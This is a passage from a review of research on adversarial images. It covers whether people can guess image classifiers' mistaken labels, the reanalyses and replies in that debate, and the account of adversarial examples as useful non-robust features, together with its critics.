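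The bias is good evidence that people detect something in the perturbations related to the target class. It is much weaker evidence that they use it to recognise objects, because someone can find straight lines slightly more truck-like without using them to recognise trucks. The participants did not mistake omelettes for cats. The explanation that people and networks recognise objects in similar ways would be more convincing if the same perturbations also changed what people saw, or if people and networks agreed more closely about which pictures had the strongest effect.

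As of December 2026, no other team appears to have published a direct replication. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changed only image credits and references, so the original results are unchanged. The closest published critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dates from 2020 and mainly concerns fooling images. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak and depended on which images the researchers chose and how they designed the task.

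People and networks can share a small sensitivity and still disagree widely about what a picture shows. Reznik and colleagues built images to make pairs of robust networks disagree. On the images built for pairs that included it, each network's answers matched people's only about as often as expected by chance.

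## Whether people can guess the network's wrong answer

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for shared features indirectly, by measuring a slight bias over many comparisons. A more direct method is to show people an image that fooled a network and ask which label the network gave it. Zhou and Firestone did this in 2019 with 1,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They told participants that a machine that labels pictures sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers, with no time limit. They kept data from 1,595 people after excluding those who quit early or typically answered in less than a second.

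### Eight experiments on five sets of images

The first four experiments used 48 of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved from formulas, including the red stitching that AlexNet labelled "baseball". One group of participants chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. A poor alternative can make the choice easy, so a second group chose between AlexNet's first- and second-ranked labels. A third group chose from all 48 labels. A fourth group had the same 48 labels, but the researchers asked them "What is this?" instead of asking for the machine's answer.

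The fifth experiment reversed the task. Participants saw a label with five photographs of that class, and picked the best match from eight images of coloured static. The sixth was the digit test described in the first section, which used 100 images made with Papernot and colleagues' attack.

The last two experiments used images that had fooled Inception V3. One used 22 photographs in which a small patch of noise near one corner made the network mislabel the image, for example as a milk can instead of a subway train. The other used 106 computer-rendered objects with misleading surface textures, each shown from three viewpoints, including an orange that the network labelled "power drill". In both experiments, participants chose between the network's label and a random one, with example photographs of each.

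| Images and task | Chance level | Average agreement with the network | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 50% | 74% | 98% | 94% |
| Fooling images, network's second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% | 71% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2% | 10% | 88% | 79% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% | 81% |
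| Static, eight images | 12.5% | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 11% | 16% | 89% | 73% |
| Corner patches, random alternative | 50% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| 3D objects, random alternative | 50% | 60% | 83% | 78% |

People agreed with the network more often than chance in every experiment, so the images must contain something that people also associate with the network's label, at least when they compare it with the other labels offered. The fall from 74% to 62% shows that some of the agreement in the first experiment depended on weak alternative labels.

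The two 48-label experiments gave almost identical results, so participants may have simply picked the label that fitted best, whichever question they were asked, rather than reasoning about a machine.

### What "above chance" means here

Zhou and Firestone based most of their conclusions on the last two columns of the table. They reported an average only for the first experiment. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, psychologists at the University of Bristol, calculated the other averages from the published data.

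The difference between the two measures is largest with 48 labels. A person who guesses at random on 48 images will match the network on one of them, on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, and counted half of the people with exactly one match. The Bristol team worked out how random guessers would score under this rule. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution with 48 trials and a 1/48 chance of success on each:

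P(no matches) = (47/48)⁴⁸ ≈ 36.4%

P(one match) = 48 × (1/48) × (47/48)⁴⁷ ≈ 37.2%

P(two or more) = 100% − 36.4% − 37.2% ≈ 26.4%

Score = 26.4% + ½ × 37.2% ≈ 45%.

A group of people guessing at random would thus score about 45% on the measure that gave 88% and 90% for real participants. The score also rises steeply with small increases in agreement. If everyone had a 5% chance of matching the network on each image, or two to three matches in 48 on average, the group would score about 81%. The measure therefore barely distinguishes weak agreement from strong agreement. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the images.

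Chaz Firestone, a co-author of the original study, reviewed the Bristol article, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, and the journal printed the reviews and replies alongside it. Firestone argued that a baseline of 45% makes the result more impressive, since readers would have assumed 50%. He compared the two measures to two ways of testing a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. A researcher could measure the average weight loss or count how many people lost any weight. If 95% of dieters lose weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if they lose only a pound each.

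Firestone wanted to disprove a claim by Nguyen and colleagues, who had called fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He reported that Nguyen now agreed the phrase might have been an overstatement. The Bristol team replied that Nguyen and colleagues had said only that such images can be produced, and had noted that some are recognisable to anyone who knows the label. The team also objected that Zhou and Firestone went further than the diet argument allows when they wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices".

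Counting the people who agreed with the network more often than chance doesn't measure how strong the agreement was, so the average is also needed. On average, people chose the network's label 10% of the time, which is five times the chance level but still means they chose a different label nine times out of ten. Careful viewers might do better. Firestone pointed out that participants often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read all 48 labels.

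The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* applied a stricter rule, counting only people whose own scores were significantly above chance. This reduced the share from 98% to 81% in the first experiment, from 91% to 31% in the second, and from 81% to 8% for static. But the rule can miss real agreement when each person does only a few trials. With eight images of static, a participant had to match at least five to count, so someone who saw a real resemblance in three or four would not have counted.

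### Where the agreement comes from

Agreement varied widely between images. The Bristol team found that an image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and people usually chose that label. An image labelled "computer keyboard" contains repeated rectangles, which fit a keyboard but also fit other things. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. The team said a "subset" of images drove the result, but Firestone objected that the remaining 27 are a majority. He added that when people had only two options, agreement was significantly above chance for 41 of the 48.

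In the experiment where people guessed the machine's answer from 48 labels, the network's label was their most common answer for only 12 images. It was among their five most common answers for 63% of images, compared with about 10% expected by chance, but on average it ranked ninth. The network's label was therefore a common answer for many images without being the most common, and for some images people chose other labels entirely.

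The Bristol team explain most of this as educated guessing. A participant notices that an image is orange and curved, rules out labels that don't fit, and guesses among the rest. As a rough calculation, if participants can rule out a wrong label with probability r and otherwise guess at random, they will be right (1 + r)/2 of the time with two options. The observed 74% gives an r of about 0.48. With 48 labels, about 25 would then remain, including the network's, and a guess among them would be right about 4% of the time.

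The observed figure was 10%, so ruling out half the labels on every image is not enough to explain it. The extra agreement could come from a few images, such as the fence, that point to a single label.

Firestone replied that his own article had already raised the possibility of superficial resemblance. It had, but Zhou and Firestone had taken their second experiment as evidence against that possibility, concluding that people appreciate "deeper features" that separate the network's first choice from close competitors. The Bristol team questioned whether the network's second choice was a close competitor. The network's confidence in its first choice was above 99%, so its second choice received less than 1% and might not be the label people would find most tempting.

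The other image sets also had problems. According to the blog post, the corner patches often look like miniature pictures of the target class, such as a small fish, and the designers of that attack had noticed this too. Participants who recognised the fish were using the same visible features as the network, but a person asked about the whole photograph would presumably name the large object in the middle instead of the fish.

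According to the blog post, people shown the altered digits answered "8" far more often than anything else, whichever digit the network had reported. The added pixels may make many digits look more like an 8. If each digit was the target equally often, always answering "8" would score only at chance, so this habit can't explain the whole average score of 16%. But that average is only 5 points above chance, so this is some of the weakest evidence in the study.

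Participants saw the same eight static images on every trial, so they could rule out images they had already matched to another label. According to the blog post, this may be why agreement rose over the eight trials, whereas Zhou and Firestone attributed the rise to practice. Elimination can help someone who already recognises a few of the images, but someone guessing at random will match one image in eight on average, with or without it. The blog post's trend line also starts at about 23% agreement on the first trial, when participants had nothing to eliminate, compared with 12.5% by chance. People therefore saw some resemblance between the images and their labels, perhaps in the small central shape described in both reports.

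### Five tests of how far the agreement extends

The Bristol team then ran five experiments of their own to find out when the agreement disappears. They recruited 200 people online for each.

They first tested the educated-guess explanation by changing the options that appeared alongside the network's label. They took ten of the 48 fooling images, all of which the network had labelled with more than 99% confidence, and gave participants four options for each. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". Half of the participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels. The other half chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange shape.

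Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones, against a chance level of 25%. The elimination rate estimated above would predict about 46% with three random alternatives, close to the observed 49.8%. People could apparently use the orange curve to narrow down the options, but it rarely led them to "volcano" specifically. The network had ranked "volcano" above all 999 other labels, including the three that people found about as convincing.

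Firestone objected that the researchers had chosen the alternatives by eye, so it was unsurprising that other people also found them convincing. The researchers acknowledged this danger. They claim only that agreement depends heavily on which labels people see, not that it would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000. *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, a conference paper by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), reports the same 28.5% with the same spread between participants, so both papers evidently report one set of data rather than an experiment and its replication.

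The second experiment tested whether people and networks have the same idea of what certain classes look like, such as tiled roofs. If they do, people should agree with the network on any fooling image of that class. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five images for each class, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. One new group then saw the best images and another saw the worst, both with random alternatives.

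Agreement was well above 25% for the best images and significantly below it for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. For "tile roof", one image got 75% agreement and another about 17%. Firestone pointed out that anyone who selects the least recognisable images will find low agreement, and that he and Zhou had used the images Nguyen and colleagues chose to print. His objection matters for estimating how often people agree with networks in general, but less for the question about classes, because a network that used people's idea of a tiled roof should not have been so confident about an image that people actively rejected.

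The third experiment compared four kinds of fooling image from Nguyen and colleagues. There were static images and formula-made patterns that had fooled a network trained on ImageNet, and the same two types for a network trained on handwritten digits. Participants chose from ten options each time, so chance was 10%. They agreed with the ImageNet network about 26% of the time. For the digit network, they agreed 13.5% of the time on patterns and 10.4% on static, the latter indistinguishable from chance. The researchers attribute even the 13.5% largely to participants' habit of answering "0" and "1" whatever the image.

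Agreement also varied between images of the same kind. In the 2019 conference paper, it ranged from 5% to 59% for individual formula-made images and from 3% to 53% for static images, again with ten options. Dujmović and colleagues argue that people would have been more consistent if they could work out how a network classifies images.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers made their own static. They used gradients to change random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, assigned a chosen label with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three such images and five real photographs of a class, and had to pick which of the three images contained an object from that class. They scored at the chance level of 33%, and did not do significantly better on any single image. Networks can therefore assign a label with high confidence to patterns in which people do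 not detect the class. Firestone considered this the most interesting of the experiments.

The last experiment addressed the reviewers' objection that adversarial images do not always transfer from one network to another, so a failure to transfer to people need not mean that human vision is fundamentally different. The researchers selected 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten convolutional networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks much more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives resembled the image. Two networks chosen at random agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

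The design of this experiment also made people more likely to disagree with the networks. The first author had removed images that looked like the class, and the team had based the similar-looking alternatives on labels that 20 other people suggested for the same images. Participants therefore had to choose between the networks' label and things that people had already said they saw. Even so, the result shows that an image can fool a wide range of networks without giving people much reason to prefer the networks' label to a good alternative.

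### Do people miss the patterns or ignore them?

Zhou and Firestone had deliberately tested images with visible patterns. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even if "gibbon" were one of two options, but they did not regard this as evidence that people recognise objects differently from networks. A network receives exact pixel values, whereas human eyes have limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast, so the perturbation might never reach the parts of the brain that recognise objects.

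Some perturbations don't reach the screen. An ordinary display has 256 levels for each colour, and a change much smaller than one level usually disappears when the computer rounds to the nearest level.

Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture is that people will tend to judge that adversarial images resemble their target class under certain conditions. The pattern must be visible to an eye or similar sensor, the attack must work reliably and transfer to other networks, and the attacked network must recognise objects about as accurately as people do.

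The 20 images that fooled at least nine networks seem a reasonable test of this conjecture, but the result depends on what "resemble" means. People preferred the networks' label to a random one, as the conjecture predicts, but not to other labels for objects that shared the image's visible features. The conjecture is easy to satisfy if it requires only that people prefer the networks' label to a random one, because a match in colour may be enough.

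The Bristol team gave two reasons for doubting that eyesight is the main explanation. First, the same evolutionary method produced some images that people matched to the network's label and others that they did not. It would be strange if the network relied on invisible details only in the images where people disagreed. Second, many attacks change things that anyone can see, such as the colours of a photograph or the angle of an object, and people still name the object correctly. The team concluded that networks often rely on features "that humans can see but ignore". They connected this with non-robust features, which predict the label in the data but which a small perturbation can reverse.

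In his review, Firestone accepted that eyesight could not explain the results for patterns made by formulas, but still thought it might explain those for static. This distinction seems fair. People can see the static, but the faint regularities that a network uses may be too fine for them to pick out. Researchers could test this by blurring the static as the eye does and checking whether the network still gives it the same label. If it did, poor eyesight would be a weak explanation.

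Firestone also cited the images that Elsayed and colleagues made with an imitation eye as evidence that allowing for human eyesight narrows the gap between people and networks. Veerabadran and colleagues detected no clear benefit from that eye, which weakens this argument. Poor eyesight also doesn't easily explain why their participants showed only a modest bias even when the perturbations were larger and easier to see.

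### Testing people and machines under the same limits

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) developed the eyesight argument into a general case for fairer tests. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers stumble over long sentences that follow rules they know.

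Psychologists use the same distinction to compare minds. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object that seems to float. They may therefore drop toys because they control their hands poorly. In other cases, a fairer test confirms that two minds differ. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech, so researchers taught one of them sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which suggests that the shape of its throat was not the only obstacle.

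Firestone recommends three ways to make tests of people and machines fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as blurred vision, or give people machine limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Where identical tests would be unfair, they can adapt the task to each.

One of his examples of adapting a task concerns small crops of photographs. When researchers chose the crops by testing people, people recognised them down to a certain size and then suddenly failed, while the accuracy of networks seemed to decline gradually. Another team chose crops by testing a network instead, and the network's accuracy also dropped sharply. Sudden failure is therefore not unique to people, although people and the network needed different crops and so did not rely on the same details.

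The fixed list of labels matters most for fooling images. Someone free to describe the "crossword puzzle" image might mention grey bars on a swirling background, but AlexNet could not give such a description. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A forced choice hides this distinction, so a person and a network can give the same answer even though the person knows the object isn't there.

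The same reasoning applies to a network's confidence. In the 2019 conference paper, participants were far less confident in their answers than the networks, which reached 99.6%. Firestone argues that AlexNet's figure means only that one label beats the others on the list, not that the image shows the object. Zhou and Firestone had suggested that the softmax could make a group of people look equally confident. Suppose 30 people in 100 vote for one label and 20 for another. Applying the softmax to these raw counts gives the first label odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, over the second. The scale is arbitrary, but the example shows how the softmax can turn a modest lead into near certainty.

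Giving people and networks equal limits does not always make them look more alike. Zhou and Firestone gave people a fixed list of labels, as AlexNet had, but their list had at most 48 labels and AlexNet's had 1,000. A longer list would include more objects with colours and shapes like those in the image, and these would compete with the network's answer. The Bristol team tried to restore some of that competition by offering similar-looking alternatives, and agreement fell almost to chance. Firestone's principle of equal limits therefore supports their experiment as well as his own, although a fully equal test would also include the many labels that fit badly.

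Firestone accepts that some differences between people and networks remain under a fair test. His main example is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. For one version of this task, people needed six examples, while the best convolutional network tested was still not significantly better than chance after a million. The shapes were clear and both had the same two answers, so neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels explains the difference. The cause is less certain. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback connections, whose absence some researchers had blamed, might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

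A later review, *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, considers Firestone's argument and concludes that it is still unclear whether networks lack human-like visual effects or only seem to because of unfair comparisons. The Bristol experiments reduce this uncertainty for fooling images. People and networks faced different limits, but people's answers also changed with the alternatives they were given in a way that the networks' answers did not.

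### Photographs that nobody has altered

Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, used "natural adversarial examples", ordinary, unaltered photographs that many different networks consistently misclassify. For example, a network might label a bird casting a shadow "sundial", or a straw beach umbrella "broom".

In the first of five experiments, people accurately predicted which photographs networks would misclassify. They could have done this just by noticing that an object looked unusual, so in the next three experiments people had to predict the wrong label, which they could also do. In the last experiment, people still anticipated the errors when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream instead of as a choice between two options. Nartker and colleagues suggest this ability could be useful when people and machines work together.

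This last experiment partly answers the objection that agreement depends on having only two options. It is also clearer evidence of shared features than the static images are, because straw makes an umbrella look like a broom to people too, and nobody designed the photograph to do so. As with the altered digits, though, people can predict a mistake without making it. The misleading features in these photographs are also large and easy to describe, so people's success with them does not extend to the computed static, where the Bristol team found no agreement.

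## Image features that networks use and people do not

A network can classify computed static as an object with near certainty, while people see nothing in it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of the patterns behind adversarial images also occur in ordinary photographs, where they help to predict the label. On this account, an attack adds real evidence for the wrong class rather than exploiting accidental flaws in one network, but people do not use that evidence.

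### Useful features and robust features

A feature, in this account, is any rule f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. They explain the idea with two classes and write the label y as +1 for one class (cats, say) and −1 for the other (dogs). A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

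E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition even when γ = 0, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose a strong feature averages 0.8 on cats and −0.8 on dogs, a weak one averages 0.1 and −0.1, and an attacker can shift every feature by 0.3. The attack lowers the strong feature's usefulness from 0.8 to 0.5, so it remains robust. The weak feature goes from 0.1 to −0.2, so it now points to the wrong animal. Without an attack, one weak feature alone identifies the animal only 54% of the time, assuming the values follow a bell curve. But 400 such features, if independent and added together, identify it 98% of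 the time, compared with 91% for the strong feature. Under attack, the strong feature still identifies the animal 80% of the time, while the 400 weak ones almost never do.

Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered pictures, so in this invented example it would favour the 400 weak features. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or an ear is no more useful to a network than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. They therefore call adversarial images a "fundamentally human phenomenon".

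### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with correct labels.
2. For each training photograph they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one on the list. Under the fixed rule, the target for every cat was "deer".
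3. They perturbed the photograph towards its target class in 100 small steps.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a cat now had the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The researchers limited the attack to a total change of 0.5 per picture (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 2 levels out of 255 per pixel value. They repeated the experiment with nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

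| Pictures and labels used for training | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The animal scores are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet labels in the nine groups are for dogs. If the test pictures were in these proportions, answering "dog" every time would score 58%.

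Because the labels were random, the perturbation was the only systematic link between a picture and its label. If perturbations were meaningless outside the first network, what the new network learned from them would not have helped it classify ordinary photographs, and it would have scored about 10%.

The fixed rule is a harder test because a network that relied on outlines and ears would learn to call cats "deer" and get nearly every test picture wrong. The 43.7% score means the faint patterns often outweighed the visible animal, even though both predicted the labels during training.

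Shared features of this kind could also explain transfer, in which adversarial images made for one network fool others. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the fixed-rule pictures, then trained five types of network on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the types that had learned most from these pictures.

### Objections and replies

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on this work, with replies from the researchers.

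One objection is that a network trained on the random-label pictures could still learn from visible features. These features start out unrelated to the labels, so the network can learn from them if the attack pushes them even slightly towards the target class. Goh (2019) measured this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a new classifier on the random-label pictures, using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. It scored 23.5%, so visible features may explain a good part of the original result. Goh compares this score with a total of 88%, which is the figure for the ImageNet animals. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, which makes the possible share larger.

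After training on the fixed-rule pictures, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The robust features in these pictures point to the wrong class, so they can't explain the network's 43.7% accuracy. Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result was better supported.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it scored 63.1% on test pictures, and then collected the 18,768 training pictures that it misclassified. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7%. In another test, Wallace used a digit-recognition network to label pictures of clothing; it labelled one dress "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

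Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which training on one network's labels transfers what that network has learned to another. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses* that distillation of features was exactly their hypothesis. For example, if the first network labels a horse on grass a "frog", the next network learns from that label that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. The new network could not do well if it had learned only useless features from the first. This reply seems right, but people may be able to see the feature in this example. Learning from wrong-looking labels is therefore evidence that a feature is predictive, but not that people can't perceive it.

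The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built perturbations that contain no useful features. Nakkiran attacked one network while using ten others as a check. Each step raised the probability of the target class in the attacked network and of the original class in the ten others, which worked against patterns that the networks share. The perturbations still fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, with these results at ε = 8:

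| Attack | Fools a new network | Correct on ordinary test pictures | Gives the next class instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's adversarial images depend on quirks, or "bugs", of one network. A network trained on them learned to call cats "deer", as a person given the same training might.

The row for the ordinary attack also complicates Engstrom and colleagues' claim that networks trained on the fixed-rule pictures rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible object. In Nakkiran's version, the networks followed the visible object more often. When Nakkiran limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each value, the networks followed the faint patterns slightly more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%. Which features a network relies on more seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training.

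Bugs can also arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 nearly black or nearly white squares, a tenth of them with the wrong label. A simple rule for this task could withstand changes of 0.9 on the scale used. After one pass through the data, the network was robust too. With further training, it memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 could then flip its answer for almost every test square.

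Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial images come from useful features, although their title suggests that all do. On their view, this is enough to mean that fixing bugs will not make networks robust. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, published in 2026, makes the same division and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs".

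The definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes some features whose useful part is robust. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes one that adds a robust, useful pattern to a fragile, useless one. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, because such a feature exists for any data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition allows these cases, but answer that the fixed-rule experiment rules them out as an explanation, because an attack would flip only the useless part and the new network would attach the useful part to the wrong class.

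### Do these features help with other tasks?

People learn to see mostly without anyone labelling what they see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels.

They built their training pictures with a second method from Ilyas and colleagues, which starts from an unrelated photograph and adjusts the pixels until a chosen network responds internally as it did to the original picture. The new picture contains mainly robust features if the chosen network is robust, and mainly non-robust features if it is an ordinary network.

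Li and colleagues then trained networks on these pictures in four ways: with labels, by recognising altered copies of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. Next, they trained a simple classifier on the features each network had learned. They divided each classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios.

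The lowest result on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it was 0.672 and 0.134. With labels, Ilyas and colleagues had found nearly equal results on CIFAR-10, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial images also transferred well between different types of network trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training rather than "real" features.

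That conclusion depends on what "real" means. A pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is a real regularity in the data, even if it is useless for other tasks. The low scores may also show only that training without labels does little to make a network record faint patterns. The final classifier learned from the same altered pictures, whose visible content did not match their labels, so it had little to learn from if the network had not recorded the faint patterns. Human vision may ignore faint patterns for a similar reason.

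Li and colleagues also questioned the account's claim about robust features, finding that changing the training pictures alone gives limited protection. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that an ordinary network trained on the robust pictures kept 21.9% accuracy under an attack that reduced a normally trained one to 0%. Using a stronger set of attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels, Li and colleagues found only 12.4% accuracy, and even less with the other three kinds of training.

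In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images, a more practical test of whether the features are useful. Networks that learned only from the perturbations scored 59% on tissue slides (11% by guessing) and 82% on detecting pneumonia (50% by guessing). Because the labels were random, Goh's objection applies too, so some of this accuracy may come from visible features.

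The team also compared ordinary networks, which can use every feature, with networks trained to rely mainly on robust ones. They tested both kinds of network on clean images and on images damaged by blur, noise, compression and the like.

| Network | Tissue slides, clean → damaged | Retinal scans, clean → damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% → 24.9% | 82.9% → 27.7% |
| Robust | 76.1% → 45.8% | 72.6% → 60.9% |

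Non-robust features seem to help networks when new images resemble the training images and to hurt them when the images change. The images in this test were damaged artificially, and the researchers did not train the ordinary networks to handle such damage. That training might have narrowed the gap. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, so a doctor looking at them would miss much that is visible at full size.

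Non-robust features can mislead networks even when an image has not been damaged or attacked. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to these features.

### Real patterns or artefacts?

A faint pattern in an X-ray that predicts disease might be a sign of the disease that doctors can't see, or it might come from the way the network processes the image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, considers this problem. Buckner accepts that non-robust features are more than noise in one training set, because they predict the labels of new data. People may miss these features because human eyesight is too coarse, or because the mind can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture.

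A feature can help predict an image's label without being a property of the object shown. Buckner therefore calls for a theory of artefacts, which are patterns created by the processing itself. In photography, for example, the bright rings of lens flare come from the lens rather than the scene, but they reliably indicate a strong light nearby. Some non-robust features may be artefacts, while others may be real patterns that people cannot perceive.

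A doctor could learn something about a disease from a real pattern, but only about the network from an artefact, which might vanish with a new scanner or software version. The experiments so far don't distinguish between the two. Mouton and colleagues' networks lost accuracy when the images were blurred, but blurring would remove a fine biological texture as well as an artefact. It would be more informative to check whether the pattern persists across scanners and types of network, and whether it changes when the disease does.

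Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a way that a network's processing could make it vulnerable. A network can store more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so these side effects stay small, but an attacker can activate many together. For example, if 80 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the "dog" feature rises by 80 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.4, even though nothing in the picture looks like a dog.

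Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units. More overlap between features generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training on adversarial inputs reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, a full-sized network, they could measure overlap only indirectly. Robust versions appeared to have less overlap, but the researchers could not change the overlap to test whether robustness changed too.

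They also explain the wrong-label experiment by proposing that the perturbation activates combinations of features that are useful in their own right, so a new network can learn from them. For this to work across different types of network, the features would have to overlap in similar ways in each. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead gives a geometric account, which attributes adversarial examples to the vast range of images that a network accepts as members of each class.

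### Texture and shape

Networks also differ from people in how they use features that anyone can see. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2019 with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People almost always choose the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet relied mainly on texture. Shape bias is the share of these pictures that a viewer classifies by shape. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) reports a human shape bias of 99%, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 96%.

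Newer designs have narrowed the gap, some more than others. Subramanian and colleagues describe vision transformers as shape-biased, like people, but the two that Veerabadran and colleagues tested relied on shape only slightly more than similar convolutional networks did. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that recent generative models, which learn what images look like, with or without also learning their labels, come closer to people.

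Learning to generate images may not explain the generative models' advantage, because these models usually also differ from ordinary classifiers in size, design and training data. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the advantage. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves the outline, so a model could gain shape bias just from losing fine detail.

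Chang Ortega and colleagues isolated the effect of the training goal by training 11 versions of one network, with goals ranging from purely classifying to purely generative. A version trained on a mixture of the two goals had the most human-like shape bias, and a mixed version was also the most human-like on five other comparisons. Shape bias therefore depends on the training goal even when the design and the data stay the same.

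Texture bias is different from reliance on non-robust features, though the two are easy to confuse. An elephant-skin texture is large, visible and hard to erase with a small perturbation, so it can be a robust feature that people see but choose not to rely on. The test for texture bias also contains no changes computed to fool a network, so a network could match people on it and still be easy to attack.

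### Coarse and fine detail

Subramanian and colleagues measured how much people and networks depend on detail of different sizes. They describe size by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across a picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail.

Researchers converted ImageNet photographs to grey, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added random noise confined to one of seven frequency bands. Noise in a band hurts recognition only if the person or network relies on that band. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the same 1,100 pictures into 16 classes. The people had no time limit. For each band, the researchers found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%, and fitted a curve to show which frequencies mattered most.

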